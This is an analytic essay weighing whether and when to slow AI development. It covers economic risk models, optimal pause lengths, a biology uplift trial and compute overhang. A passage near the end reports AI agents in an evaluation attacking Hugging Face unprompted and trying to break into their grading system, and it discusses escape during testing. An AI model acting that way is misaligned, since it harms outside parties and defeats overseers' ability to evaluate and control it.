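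How long this takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Economists describe this with a number called γ. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. If γ is 2 or more, well-being has a ceiling that no amount of consumption can exceed. Jones gets these results:

| γ | Consumption when people should stop | Years of use | Total risk of extinction |
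|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 times today's level | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 times | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 times | 2.4 | 2% |

If δ is 2% instead, the expected loss in the first year is 12%, which is more than the gain of 10%, so people should never start, whatever γ is. The model shows that a difference in risk much smaller than the disagreement among experts can change the best choice from 40 years of use to none. Jones says he made up both values of δ, so nobody can use the model to decide whether to slow down.

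When γ is 2, an average American already has six sevenths of the greatest well-being that consumption could provide, so even infinite consumption would justify at most a 14% risk of everyone dying. Very fast growth is therefore a poor reason to take large risks of that kind, at least for people who are already well off. People in poor countries have much more to gain, and Jones expects them to be more willing to take the risk.

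Longer lives don't run into this ceiling. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, quotes Jones as saying that if AI halved mortality, the acceptable risk would rise from 4% to "25 percent or even more". Bostrom's formula similarly implies that doubling the remaining 40 years of life to 80 would be worth a risk of up to 23% at a discount rate of 3%. So for people in rich countries, the case against delay rests mostly on medicine, not on economic growth.

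Jones has a worry similar to Häggström's about who decides. He told Stanford's business school that the entrepreneurs who design AI may be more willing to take such gambles than the average person. They could disagree with the public about how much risk is acceptable even if everyone agreed about the facts.

The simple model also leaves out the possibility that people learn to make AI safer while they wait. Houlden (2024) extended Jones's work to include pauses and, after correcting an error in his code, found that a pause is the best choice in some cases.

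### How much science would a slowdown postpone?

Under most proposed slowdowns, people could keep using existing models. Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that there is a "massive product overhang", meaning that people have only begun to learn what current models can do (Reed, 2026). He thinks people would keep finding better ways to use these models even if developers stopped training new ones for ten years. Reed Albergotti, a journalist at Semafor, likewise expects current capabilities to support years of innovation if companies build enough data centres. The AI Futures Project also forecasts fast growth under the slowdown it proposes in *AI 2040: Plan A*.

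These are predictions. When Reed asked why the overhang didn't yet show up in growth statistics, Irving pointed mainly to how useful the models already are for programming and analysis. He also admits that stronger models would do more things, better and probably more cheaply. He expects an aligned superintelligence to solve ageing, but he argues that the world can wait for it. That is easier to accept for economic growth than for people who will die in the meantime.

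Researchers could still get more out of existing models, which would reduce how far a delay sets science back. Suppose that the next generation of AI would make research ten times as fast as it is without AI, as Amodei's century in a decade implies, and that existing models could make it twice as fast. Without a slowdown, researchers would complete a century's work in ten years. If the next generation came a year late, they would do two years' work during the delay and the other 98 years' work in 9.8 years. They would finish after 10.8 years, so the slowdown would postpone the results by less than ten months. If existing models could make research five times as fast, it would postpone them by six months.

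The benefit of stronger AI also varies between fields. Mathematicians can check a proof without a laboratory, and a computer can check one written in a suitable formal language, so a better model could speed up mathematics almost immediately. Biologists have to grow cells, wait for animals to age and repeat experiments that fail. Jones lists protein folding among the problems on which AI has exceeded expectations. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape in minutes or hours, while laboratory work could take months or years. But a protein's shape is only a starting point for a drug, which chemists still have to make and doctors have to test on patients.

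Testing can take most of the time needed to develop a medicine. Moderna and its partners at the US National Institutes of Health settled on the design of their Covid-19 vaccine within days of the virus's genome being published in January 2020, but US regulators didn't authorise it until December. Even an AI that designed vaccines perfectly could have saved only a few days, unless it could also have predicted the results of the trials. This testing was exceptionally quick, and a trial of a treatment for ageing might have to follow people for many years to find out whether they live longer.

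Bostrom agrees that in the period just before superintelligence, clinical trials and worldwide distribution would keep AI from reducing death rates quickly. But his go/no-go model assumes that death rates fall as soon as the launch succeeds. If they fell ten years later, the highest acceptable risk at a 3% discount rate would drop from 44% to 31%. If they fell 20 years later, it would drop to 21%.

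Whether slow drug trials reduce the harm from slowing AI depends on why the trials are slow. If every drug needs eight years of testing, a drug that researchers discover a year later will reach patients a year later. The slowdown then causes as many deaths as it would if testing took no time, but eight years further in the future. A slowdown may do less harm if trials are slow because hospitals can't run enough of them. Suppose that researchers with existing models propose 300 promising drugs a year and hospitals can test only 100. A stronger model that let researchers propose 1,000 would help only if the best 100 were better than the best 100 today. With so few trials available, money for more of them could save more lives than a stronger model.

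Some of the medical benefits may not need superintelligence. Bostrom accepts that effective anti-ageing treatments from weaker or specialised AI, or from ordinary research, could make a much later launch the better choice. If such treatments gave people 100 more years instead of 40, the limit at a 3% discount rate would fall from 44% to 23%. He finds this scenario more plausible if AGI is still several decades away, because medicine would otherwise have little time to develop the treatments first.

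A slowdown could restrict only the most capable general models and leave narrow scientific systems alone. A system that predicts protein shapes, for example, can't automate AI research or take over a government, so there is no need to stop it. People would still miss out on discoveries that only a more capable general system could make, and nobody knows how much of medicine depends on those. If existing models and better laboratories are enough to cure ageing, a few years without stronger AI would cause few deaths, but if a cure requires superintelligence, each year of delay could lead to up to 62 million.

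## Whether faster science raises or lowers other risks

Faster science would bring new medicines and better defences against pandemics and wars, but also better weapons. Slowing AI would delay both the defences and the weapons, so it could make other disasters more or less likely. This effect is the term ΔR in the accounting, and people disagree even about whether it is positive or negative.

### Two kinds of danger

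State risk is danger that accumulates for as long as a condition lasts. While several countries keep nuclear weapons ready to launch, for example, every year brings some chance of nuclear war. Transition risk is danger faced once, during the change to a new condition. For example, some physicists feared that the first atomic test would set fire to the atmosphere. Delaying the test by a year would not have doubled that risk and would have given them another year to check their calculations.

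Suppose that the world faces a state risk of 0.2% a year and that superintelligence would end it. If this were the only danger, people should build superintelligence as soon as they could, since a ten-year delay would mean a 2% chance of disaster for no benefit. Now suppose that the launch also carries a one-off risk of 10%, and that each year of preparation removes a fifth of whatever remains of it:

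| Years of delay | Risk while waiting | Risk at the launch | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 8% | 8.2% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| 11 | 2.2% | 0.9% | 3.0% |
| 30 | 5.8% | 0.01% | 5.8% |

The first year of delay removes 2 percentage points of launch risk and adds only 0.2 points of state risk. The total risk is lowest after 11 years, because each further year of waiting would add more state risk than preparation would remove from the launch risk. If preparation removed only a hundredth of the launch risk each year, delay would never be worth it. If superintelligence did not lower the state risk, that risk would be no reason to hurry.

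*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) explains that AI itself poses both kinds of danger. A model already in use has more chances to do harm the longer people use it, while training a stronger one brings unknown risks. Slower development prolongs the first danger without changing the second, and a pause prevents the second only until training resumes. Extra time therefore helps only if safety researchers use it well. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models a slowdown, assumes that a year of safety research reduces both dangers to about 36% of what they would otherwise have been. Gan notes that nobody has measured how much protection safety research provides.

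### Growing out of danger

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025) that stopping technological development is safe only if no risky technology exists yet. Since risky technology does exist, they think the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. Philip Trammell is an economist at Stanford, and Aschenbrenner also argues that the United States must win the AI race.

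In the 2024 version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) start from the hazard rate, the chance per year that human activity causes extinction or something equally bad and permanent. They write it as

hazard = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

Here δ̄ is a constant and A is the level of technology, which determines how much people could consume. They consume a share x of that amount and give up the rest for safety, for example by paying to detect new diseases or by banning a profitable but dangerous product.

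The paper assumes that α is above zero, so new technology makes the world more dangerous if nobody does anything about it. It also assumes that β is greater than α, so a society that spent all its further growth on safety would become safer. With α = 1 and β = 2, the hazard doubles if technology doubles and people consume everything they can. If they keep their consumption at its original level instead, x falls to ½ and the hazard becomes 2 × (½)², or half its original level.

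The cumulative risk X is the sum of the hazard over all future years, and the chance of never having a catastrophe is e^−X. Faster growth can reduce X by shortening a dangerous period. If the hazard is 0.1% a year while technology is at a certain stage, getting through that stage in five years instead of ten reduces the risk from 1% to 0.5%.

Growth also makes people willing to pay more for safety because, as in Jones's model, richer people value extra consumption less and survival more. A government that weighs consumption against survival correctly will accept a rising hazard at first and later pay to reduce it. Economists call this kind of rise and fall a Kuznets curve.

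In the paper's example, the economy grows by 2% a year and the hazard is now about 0.1%. The hazard starts to fall in about 25 years, and the chance of avoiding a catastrophe forever is about 65%. Jumping ten years ahead would raise that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points.

These are small numbers compared with the risks people discuss for AI. At a hazard of 0.1% a year, freezing all technology for a year adds a tenth of a percentage point of risk. On this measure, the freeze would be worth it even if it only reduced the chance of losing control of AI from 15% to 14.8%. The conclusion depends on the 0.1%, which the paper takes from a much-cited figure by the economist Nicholas Stern. Nobody has measured it. Someone who believes that other dangers amount to 1% a year, and that AI would quickly end them, should want each year of delay to reduce the risk of losing control of AI by at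 least one percentage point.

The model's case for growth also depends on caring about the very distant future. If technology stayed at today's level forever, a hazard of 0.1% a year would add up to a 9.5% risk over the next century and make a catastrophe almost certain in the end. If growth continues, the paper's formulas give a risk of about 13% over the next century, because the hazard rises before it falls. Growth becomes the safer choice only after about three centuries. A comment on the forum post *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* makes a similar point, that stopping growth might be better than continuing if the risk would peak at a very high level. But hardly anyone who wants to slow AI wants technology to stand still forever, and a pause of a year or two changes these totals very little.

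### When the argument fails

The paper shows that if the safest growth rate is above zero, permanent stagnation is a mistake. Actual growth could still be faster than the safest rate, which matters a lot if AI is about to make research ten times as fast. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a blog post for executives, goes further than the paper when it concludes that slowing technological progress usually makes civilisation more likely to fail when danger already exists.

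Growth can be too fast if the danger comes from discovering new technologies rather than from living with them. Suppose research doubles in speed, so the same discoveries take half the time. If the yearly hazard also doubles, the total risk stays the same. If the yearly hazard quadruples, perhaps because people have no time to learn from one experiment before starting the next, the total risk doubles. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that the effect of speed on this kind of risk is ambiguous. They find that a good safety policy can still make speed the better choice, especially when one precaution covers many experiments. Testing wastewater for new viruses does this, whereas every laboratory has to buy its own protective equipment.

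The model also requires γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, to be above 1. Otherwise, even a well-governed society never spends enough on safety, and a catastrophe is certain to happen eventually. Most of the estimates the paper cites support a value above 1.

It is much less clear that governments will spend the right amount. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) points to a dramatic rise in the share of spending that goes to health, which suggests that people buy more safety as they get richer. But health care mostly protects the people who pay for it, while protection against a global catastrophe benefits everyone, so each country has a reason to leave the expense to others. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risk, or roughly a dollar for every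 million dollars of output. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this estimate leaves out a lot, such as the income that societies forgo because of safety regulations.

Rivalry makes good policy even less likely. A comment in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of an early draft, argues that fear of conquest can lead countries to spend money on dangerous technology however rich they are. This is the situation the race argument describes. Aschenbrenner can't rely on wealth to make states cautious while arguing that China makes it too dangerous for the United States to hold back. He could reply that states will become cautious once somebody has won, but by then they will already have built the most dangerous technology.

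Other models lead to the opposite conclusion because they start from different assumptions. In one scenario in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), advanced AI runs the world and does nothing to reduce existential risks. The hazard in that scenario rises with consumption, so faster growth makes extinction more likely. We can't tell from either model whether AI would in fact help to contain other dangers.

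Finally, the case for speed depends on everything relevant to safety speeding up together. In a simple example from Trammell and Aschenbrenner, technology raises the hazard in proportion to (1 + t)^k, where t is time, while policies and protective tools that improve at their own pace divide it by (1 + t)². If k is 0.5, the hazard falls quickly enough for civilisation to have a chance of surviving forever. If faster science raises k to 1.5, the hazard still falls every year, but so slowly that this chance is zero.

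### Can institutions keep up?

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, give reasons to expect this kind of imbalance. They think AI is likely to produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. To illustrate the problem, they imagine that everything invented between 1925 and 2025 had arrived by 1935. The first atomic bomb test would have come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide in 24 hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

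Tenfold faster progress would only make the same events happen faster if people's thinking and institutions sped up as much, but people are hard to speed up. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare progress speeding up without them to a century of normal progress in which everyone was awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. Institutions also have fixed timetables. In 2020 the American drug regulator had to give at least 15 days' notice of a meeting about a Covid-19 vaccine, and the meeting took place almost a month after the company announced its trial results.

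Suppose a government needs three years to regulate a new technology. If science advances at its usual speed, the government is three years of progress behind. At ten times that speed, it is behind by what would usually be 30 years of progress, and halving the faster speed would reduce this to 15. On this view, slowing AI could reduce the other risks, which would make ΔR negative.

MacAskill and Moorhouse don't draw that conclusion. They say they are not arguing that faster progress would be worse than the usual pace, and they mostly recommend preparation, such as designing new institutions early and building AI tools that help people make decisions. Such tools could help institutions speed up too, but some of the dangers might arrive before AI advisers are good enough to help, and officials would still have to read the advice, trust it and agree on what to do.

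Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis describes how faster science could end in catastrophe. He compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been beneficial or mixed, but there may be a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. In his "easy nukes" thought experiment, anyone can make a nuclear bomb at home. Real bombs turned out to need rare materials and large factories, but physicists could not have known this in advance. If only one person in ten million wanted to use a homemade bomb, that would be about 800 people worldwide.

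Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls its semi-anarchic default condition. In this condition, at least a few people want to cause destruction, the police can't reliably stop every individual or small group, and countries can't reliably solve global problems together. *Civilizational vulnerabilities*, a summary of his article, defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a fall of more than half in world output for over a decade.

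If Bostrom's hypothesis is right, the assumption that β is greater than α may be wrong, because spending may buy very little protection against a weapon that anyone can make. Trammell and Aschenbrenner could answer that better policing is a form of safety spending, which richer societies can more easily afford. But surveillance good enough to stop every home-made weapon would also be extremely useful to a dictator, so it could lead to a different catastrophe.

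Nobody knows whether the urn contains a black ball. If it does, a slowdown only postpones the disaster unless institutions or defences improve in the meantime. Similarly, delaying the launch of superintelligence makes it safer only if safety research makes progress during the delay.

### Evidence from biology

Today's closest equivalent to "easy nukes" is the danger that AI could help untrained people make a dangerous virus. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested part of this in a randomised trial (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions in a Massachusetts laboratory between June and August 2025. Half could use the internet but no AI models. The others could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI,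 without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

The participants attempted five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The virus in the trial was a harmless one used in gene therapy. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to request. The main measure was how many completed the three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

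AI seemed to help with some of the work. About 69% of the people who had it grew the cells, compared with 55% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. They also got further in almost every stage of the tasks. But the models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

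These models are therefore unlikely to give novices a very large benefit, but the trial can't rule out a considerable one. Its organisers had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the central tasks. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. An attacker would also have to set up a laboratory, obtain the materials and combine the steps into one project, none of which the participants had to do. AI might make these tasks easier, or they might remain the main obstacles.

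Developers have released much stronger models since then, and we can infer little from the result about trained biologists. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts may benefit more because they can ask precise questions and recognise wrong answers. If so, 2025 models probably helped vaccine developers, who are nearly all experts, more than amateur terrorists. This advantage would shrink if newer models could help beginners with lab work as well as they answer experts' questions, and vaccine developers never had it over states or terrorist groups with trained staff.

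### Speeding up the defences

An intermediate position is to speed up protective technology and slow down dangerous technology, which Bostrom calls differential technological development. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main result favours general acceleration, but even they say that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may well reduce pandemic risk more than speeding or slowing all research.

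Suppose new weapons double the yearly danger every ten years and new defences halve it, so it stays constant. Speeding up or slowing down both equally doesn't change it. But if the defences arrive five years earlier and the weapons don't, the danger is about 29% lower in every later year.

This is easiest for technologies that are nearly useless to an attacker, such as better masks, wastewater testing and systems that check orders for synthetic DNA. It is much harder for general-purpose AI, because a developer can't improve a model's general ability for protective uses alone. A model that explains how to grow a virus for a vaccine can explain the same thing to someone planning an attack.

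A developer can control who uses its model. It can give defenders access some months before everyone else, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, so that they can prepare before attackers have the same tool. This works only until a rival releases something similar, and a developer that publishes a model for anyone to download gives up control permanently. Filters that block dangerous questions can also frustrate honest biologists, who ask many of the same questions.

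A pause in new models may also delay attackers more than defenders. Governments don't need better AI to stockpile masks, monitor wastewater or require DNA companies to screen their customers, so a pause would barely delay these measures, but it would delay any help that stronger models could give an attacker. The case for a pause is weaker for vaccines against unfamiliar viruses, which a stronger model might design sooner, and it is also weaker if governments don't use the time to build defences.

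## How the arrival date of AGI changes the value of slowing

Extra time helps only if people can use it, and how much they can do with it depends on how far away AGI is. This raises two easily confused questions: is a slowdown worth more if AGI is near than if it is decades away, and at what point on the way to AGI does a month of slowdown do the most good? For example, someone who expects AGI in 2029 may strongly want a slowdown but think it should start in 2028.

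### AGI in two years or in twenty

Suppose that launching AGI today would carry a 50% risk of catastrophe, and that safety researchers remove a tenth of the remaining risk every year. If AGI arrives in two years, the risk will have fallen to about 40%, and a one-year delay would cut it by another 4 percentage points. If AGI arrives in 20 years, the risk will be down to 6%, and a one-year delay would cut it by only 0.6 points. On the earlier estimate, a year's delay must cut the risk by 0.75 points to be worthwhile for people now alive, so this delay would fall slightly short.

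The arrival date of AGI hardly changes the value of slowing if researchers can achieve little before they have something close to AGI to study. If they remove only 1% of the remaining risk each year, a one-year delay cuts the risk by 0.5 percentage points when AGI is two years away and by 0.4 when it is 20 years away. So a late date makes a slowdown less urgent only if people make good use of the years before it.

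Laws and security measures also take years. *We're not ready*, a forum post from 2023, puts the chance of transformative AI within a few years at more than 10% and calls it unrealistic to expect enough protection by then. Laboratories might need years to secure their models, and nobody can schedule a breakthrough in alignment, so even decades might not be enough. Still, a government with 20 years could pass a law, see what goes wrong and amend it, while a government with two years may get only one attempt.

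If AGI is two years away, today's leaders will probably still be ahead when it arrives, and an American slowdown would use up part of the country's lead of six or seven months. If AGI is 20 years away, the ranking of competitors could change several times and the American advantage in chips may not last, so slowing alone for a year now would have less effect on who wins.

However, getting everyone to slow down together might be harder in 20 years. AI developers have recently cut the computing power needed to train a given model by about two-thirds each year. If that continued, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take two chips in ten years. Progress is unlikely to stay that fast that long, but even much slower progress would add many possible rivals, and they would have far more chips. If each rival independently has a 90% chance of joining a pause, the chance that all join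 is 73% with three rivals and 35% with ten.

Acting too early also has dangers. Bostrom warns that people who see a pause achieve nothing may refuse to support a later one that would be useful, and that warning of a catastrophe that doesn't happen discredits whoever gave the warning. Anthropic has already met this reaction. In June 2026 it wrote that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development. In *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026), a blogger found this hard to take seriously because the same people had worried in 2019 about GPT-2, which now seems quaint, but added that they might be right this time.

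### Planning without a date

Nobody knows when AGI will arrive. In January 2026 Amodei expected AI as capable as all humans within two years, according to Fortune (2026). The AI Futures Project also takes early dates seriously enough that Lifland and his colleagues have modelled rules that would start in January 2027. Bostrom models a much wider range, from AGI that already exists to AGI 20 years away, but these dates are assumptions rather than forecasts.

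Delay reduces risk most when AGI comes soon, so early dates deserve more attention than their probability alone suggests. Suppose AGI is equally likely to arrive in two years or in 20. In the example above, a one-year delay cuts the risk by 4 points if AGI arrives in two years and by 0.6 points if it arrives in 20, for an average of 2.3 points. Planning for the average date, 11 years from now, would understate the average benefit, putting it at only 1.6 points.

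A pause postpones AI's benefits whether AGI is near or far, but preparing for one sacrifices little if AGI turns out to be far away. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AGI arrives within three years, and that having an agreement ready would then cut the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points. Preparing the agreement now would reduce the overall risk by 2 percentage points, even if it is useless in the other 80% of cases. When the date is unknown, it therefore makes sense to prepare for a slowdown now and decide when to begin it as evidence comes in, rather than stop work immediately. Anthropic's "option" is roughly this, but it has no value if nobody is willing to use it when the time comes.

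### The case for slowing late

The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* notes that Amodei didn't sign the March 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause. Amodei says the question was always what anyone would do with the extra time. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it can go wrong.

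In July 2026, during an evaluation by OpenAI, a swarm of AI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to, and tried to break into the system that graded them. Some agents sacrificed themselves so that the group could succeed. Nobody could have studied this behaviour in the models of 2023. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would use a slowdown for more careful operations, alignment, testing, and interpretability (research into what happens inside a model).

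This is a good argument about experiments, but it leaves out other uses of time. Governments could have used a pause in 2023 to write laws and train inspectors, neither of which required stronger models. The argument could also justify putting off a slowdown forever, because next year's models will always teach researchers more than this year's. Amodei therefore has to say when the added danger outweighs the value of learning more. He says developers should slow down before models reach critical levels of capability, which he thinks may now be close.

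Another reason to slow late is that better AI can do more of the safety research. This helps only if researchers can tell when its work is wrong. Lifland calls the companies' plans for this "nebulous". In a discussion on LessWrong, Bostrom gives the further reason that AI short of superintelligence might speed up longevity medicine, so people could wait longer at the end.

### How long should people wait?

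Unlike his go/no-go model, Bostrom's delay models include the option of waiting. He uses them to estimate how long people should wait if safety research lowers the risk in the meantime, again counting only people now alive.

In the simplest of these models, the best wait is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p₀ is the risk of an immediate launch, and r is the rate at which safety research reduces it. The yearly chance of dying is m₀ without superintelligence (2.5%) and m₁ with it (0.07%). People should wait as long as another year's safety work improves their chances by more than another year of ordinary deaths reduces them. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% of its value each year, r is about 0.105 and the best wait is 9.4 years. The risk at launch is then about 19%. Bostrom gives these results for other values:

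| Yearly fall in the risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The longest waits make sense when safety research moves at a moderate speed. If it is very slow, waiting achieves too little to be worth it, and if it is very fast, a short wait is enough.

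Bostrom's death rate of 2.5% is too high, so these waits are probably too short even for people now alive. If the death rate stayed at today's 0.75%, the best wait in the 50% example would be 20 years instead of 9.4. The death rate will rise as these people age, so on Bostrom's other assumptions the best wait is between 9.4 and 20 years. Discounting the future at 3% a year would also lengthen the 9.4-year wait, to 11.3 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the wait falls to 6.7 years, and if each extra year of life is worth less than the last as well, it rises to 8.4.

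The models also treat catastrophe as no worse than everyone's death. One LessWrong commenter objects that powerful people might align AI to themselves and keep everyone else in permanent servitude, which could be worse than death. If a failed launch is as bad as a successful one is good, the best wait in the simplest model rises from 9.4 years to 16.

### Before and after AGI exists

In a more elaborate model, the pace of safety research changes. Progress is slow before AGI exists because researchers have to work with weaker systems. Once AGI exists, they can study it directly and use it to help them, which gives them what Bostrom calls a "safety windfall". Progress slows again after they have solved the easiest problems.

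One of his scenarios starts with a 50% risk and AGI five years away. The table follows the risk through each stage, where the last two columns come from applying his rates:

| Stage | Length | Fall in the risk per year | Fall in one month | Risk at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AGI | 5 years | 10% | 0.9% | 29.5% |
| First months with AGI | 3.6 months | 70% | 9.5% | 20.6% |
| Next year | 1 year | 25% | 2.4% | 15.4% |
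| Next five years | 5 years | 10% | 0.9% | 9.1% |
| Afterwards | no limit | 2% | 0.2% | approaches zero |

A month of research just after AGI exists removes about ten times the share of remaining risk that a month just before it does. Bostrom finds that the best pause in this scenario is 1.3 years, which covers the two fastest stages and ends with a launch at 15.4% risk. Waiting another year would raise the chance of success from 84.6% to 86.1%, a relative gain of less than 2%. But with 2.5% of people dying each year and a discount rate of 3%, that year would also make success about 5% less valuable, and the extra year of ordinary life would offset only part of that loss.

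The windfall is an assumption, since nobody has had an AGI to study. Without the windfall, if the risk kept falling by 10% a year, the best launch date would be 8.4 years from the start, or 3.4 years after AGI exists. Lifland's view that researchers need many years is closer to this case. A pause after AGI would then have to be longer, and each month of it would help no more than a month of delay before AGI.

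Bostrom also asks what people should do if they could bring AGI forward. In the same scenario, they should build it at once, pause for about four years and launch it 11 months before AGI would otherwise have existed. At the rates he assumes, the risk at launch would be about 19.5%, rather than 15.4%. He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that people should move quickly towards AGI, then be ready to slow down before putting it to full use.

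The advice to reach AGI quickly depends heavily on leaving out future generations. People now alive might accept four more percentage points of extinction risk to get longer lives sooner, but that is far too much added risk for anyone who cares about the next million years. At Bostrom's own rates of progress, someone prepared to wait 20 years in total should even prefer AGI to come late. If AGI arrives after five years, progress is very slow for almost nine of the remaining 15, and the risk ends at 7.6%, compared with 3.6% if AGI arrives after 13.7 years. This assumes that researchers don't run out of useful work before AGI, which they might. Counting future generations strengthens the advice to go slowly once AGI exists, because it makes a longer pause more attractive.

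In a further version of the model, nobody knows how dangerous the AGI is, and developers test it repeatedly during the pause. The chance of failing a test equals the system's risk, so a system with an 80% risk fails four tests in five, while one with a 10% risk fails one in ten. Developers can identify a terrible system this way but can't easily tell a 10% risk from a 20% one. The best plan is then to launch soon if the system keeps passing and keep working on it if it doesn't, rather than set a launch date in advance. Bostrom stresses that this is useful only if the people in charge base their decision on the results.

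He finds a pause by a leader with time to spare relatively attractive, because it needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. The American lead of six or seven months is too short for a pause of 1.3 years. But if the scenario starts with a 20% risk instead of 50%, the best pause is 3.6 months, which the United States could manage alone.

### The case for slowing early

Pausing at the last moment requires an agreement, or at least a law, to be ready by then. Amodei says that passing laws takes time while AI advances quickly, and he wants companies to set standards voluntarily in the meantime. If negotiating with China takes three years and AGI is two years away, a late joint pause is impossible unless someone slows development first. Lifland would therefore pause AI research now, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If China refused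 and was determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing the race.

A late pause also requires people to recognise when AGI has arrived. Bostrom admits that it may arrive through a series of improvements that people gradually put to use, rather than in a single launch. A company might run AGI for months before realising it, especially if it used the system mainly for its own research. Lifland prefers limiting the computing power companies can use for AI research to blocking models that cross certain capability thresholds. Such a limit can take effect before anyone agrees that a model is dangerous.

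The period between building AGI and launching it may be dangerous. In Bostrom's models, AGI can cause a catastrophe only once people launch it, so studying it for a year before launch is safe. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during an evaluation. If a much more capable system could escape while researchers were testing it, a pause after AGI exists would be too late. Bostrom considers that almost-AGI systems could make the world more dangerous, for example by spreading biological weapons, but he takes this as a reason to keep the pause short.

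Finally, the leader may be least willing to stop when stopping would help most. Its reward is close, its competitors are only months behind, and faster research means each month of pausing gives up more progress. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, says he sees no explanation from Amodei of why he thinks he would discover this in time and then stop.

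The evidence so far is mixed. OpenAI paused training on GPT-6 Astra for a little over two weeks before its release, so a leading company can stop when it is worried, but two weeks is much shorter than 1.3 years. A longer joint pause could be easier than it looks because companies would still have revenue. The blogger who doubted Anthropic's motives points out that it would keep earning billions during a pause. That is a reason for cynicism, but it also suggests that a leading company could afford to pause.

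Bostrom has the opposite worry, that people might never launch because each time the date came, those in charge might prefer to wait a little longer. He thinks competition would probably prevent this unless a single company or an international body controlled the decision. With several companies racing, stopping too late seems more likely than waiting too long to launch.

Slowing down early doesn't rule out slowing down later. A modest slowdown now could provide both time to arrange a longer pause later and practice in carrying one out. Lifland welcomes Anthropic's 14-day waiting period partly for this reason, although he expects it to cause only a short delay.

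### Overhang

A common objection to pauses is that they create an overhang, a stock of unused resources that lets AI advance suddenly when the pause ends. If companies stop training models but continue to buy chips and improve algorithms, the first model after the pause could be far more capable than the last one before it. Bostrom thinks this could be riskier than steady progress, partly because the world would have had no chance to adapt to models of intermediate capability. In an extreme case, a pause could last until ordinary home computers are powerful enough to build dangerous models.

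Suppose that AGI requires 1,000 times as much effective computing power as today's best models use. Effective computing power is the number of chips multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use them. If chips multiply by four each year and efficiency by three, it grows twelvefold a year. The table shows what a two-year pause achieves if it starts now and companies use everything they have as soon as it ends:

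| What stops for two years | Jump when the pause ends | AGI arrives after |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | none | 2.8 years |
| Training of new models | 144 times | 2.8 years |
| Training and the growth in chips | 9 times | 3.9 years |
| Training, the growth in chips and algorithmic research | none | 4.8 years |

In the worst case, a pause stops training but doesn't slow algorithmic research or chip purchases. AGI then arrives no later than it would have without the pause, and researchers don't see most of the models that would have come before it. But a ban on training would restrict the experiments that algorithmic research needs, and companies might buy fewer chips if they couldn't train with them. They would still want chips to run existing models for customers, though, and could use those chips for training later.

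Limiting chips as well removes most of the overhang. The remaining ninefold jump is less than one year's usual growth. A limit on chips would also reduce the computing power available for medical and scientific uses of existing models, so a pause that prevents an overhang would sacrifice more of those models' benefits.

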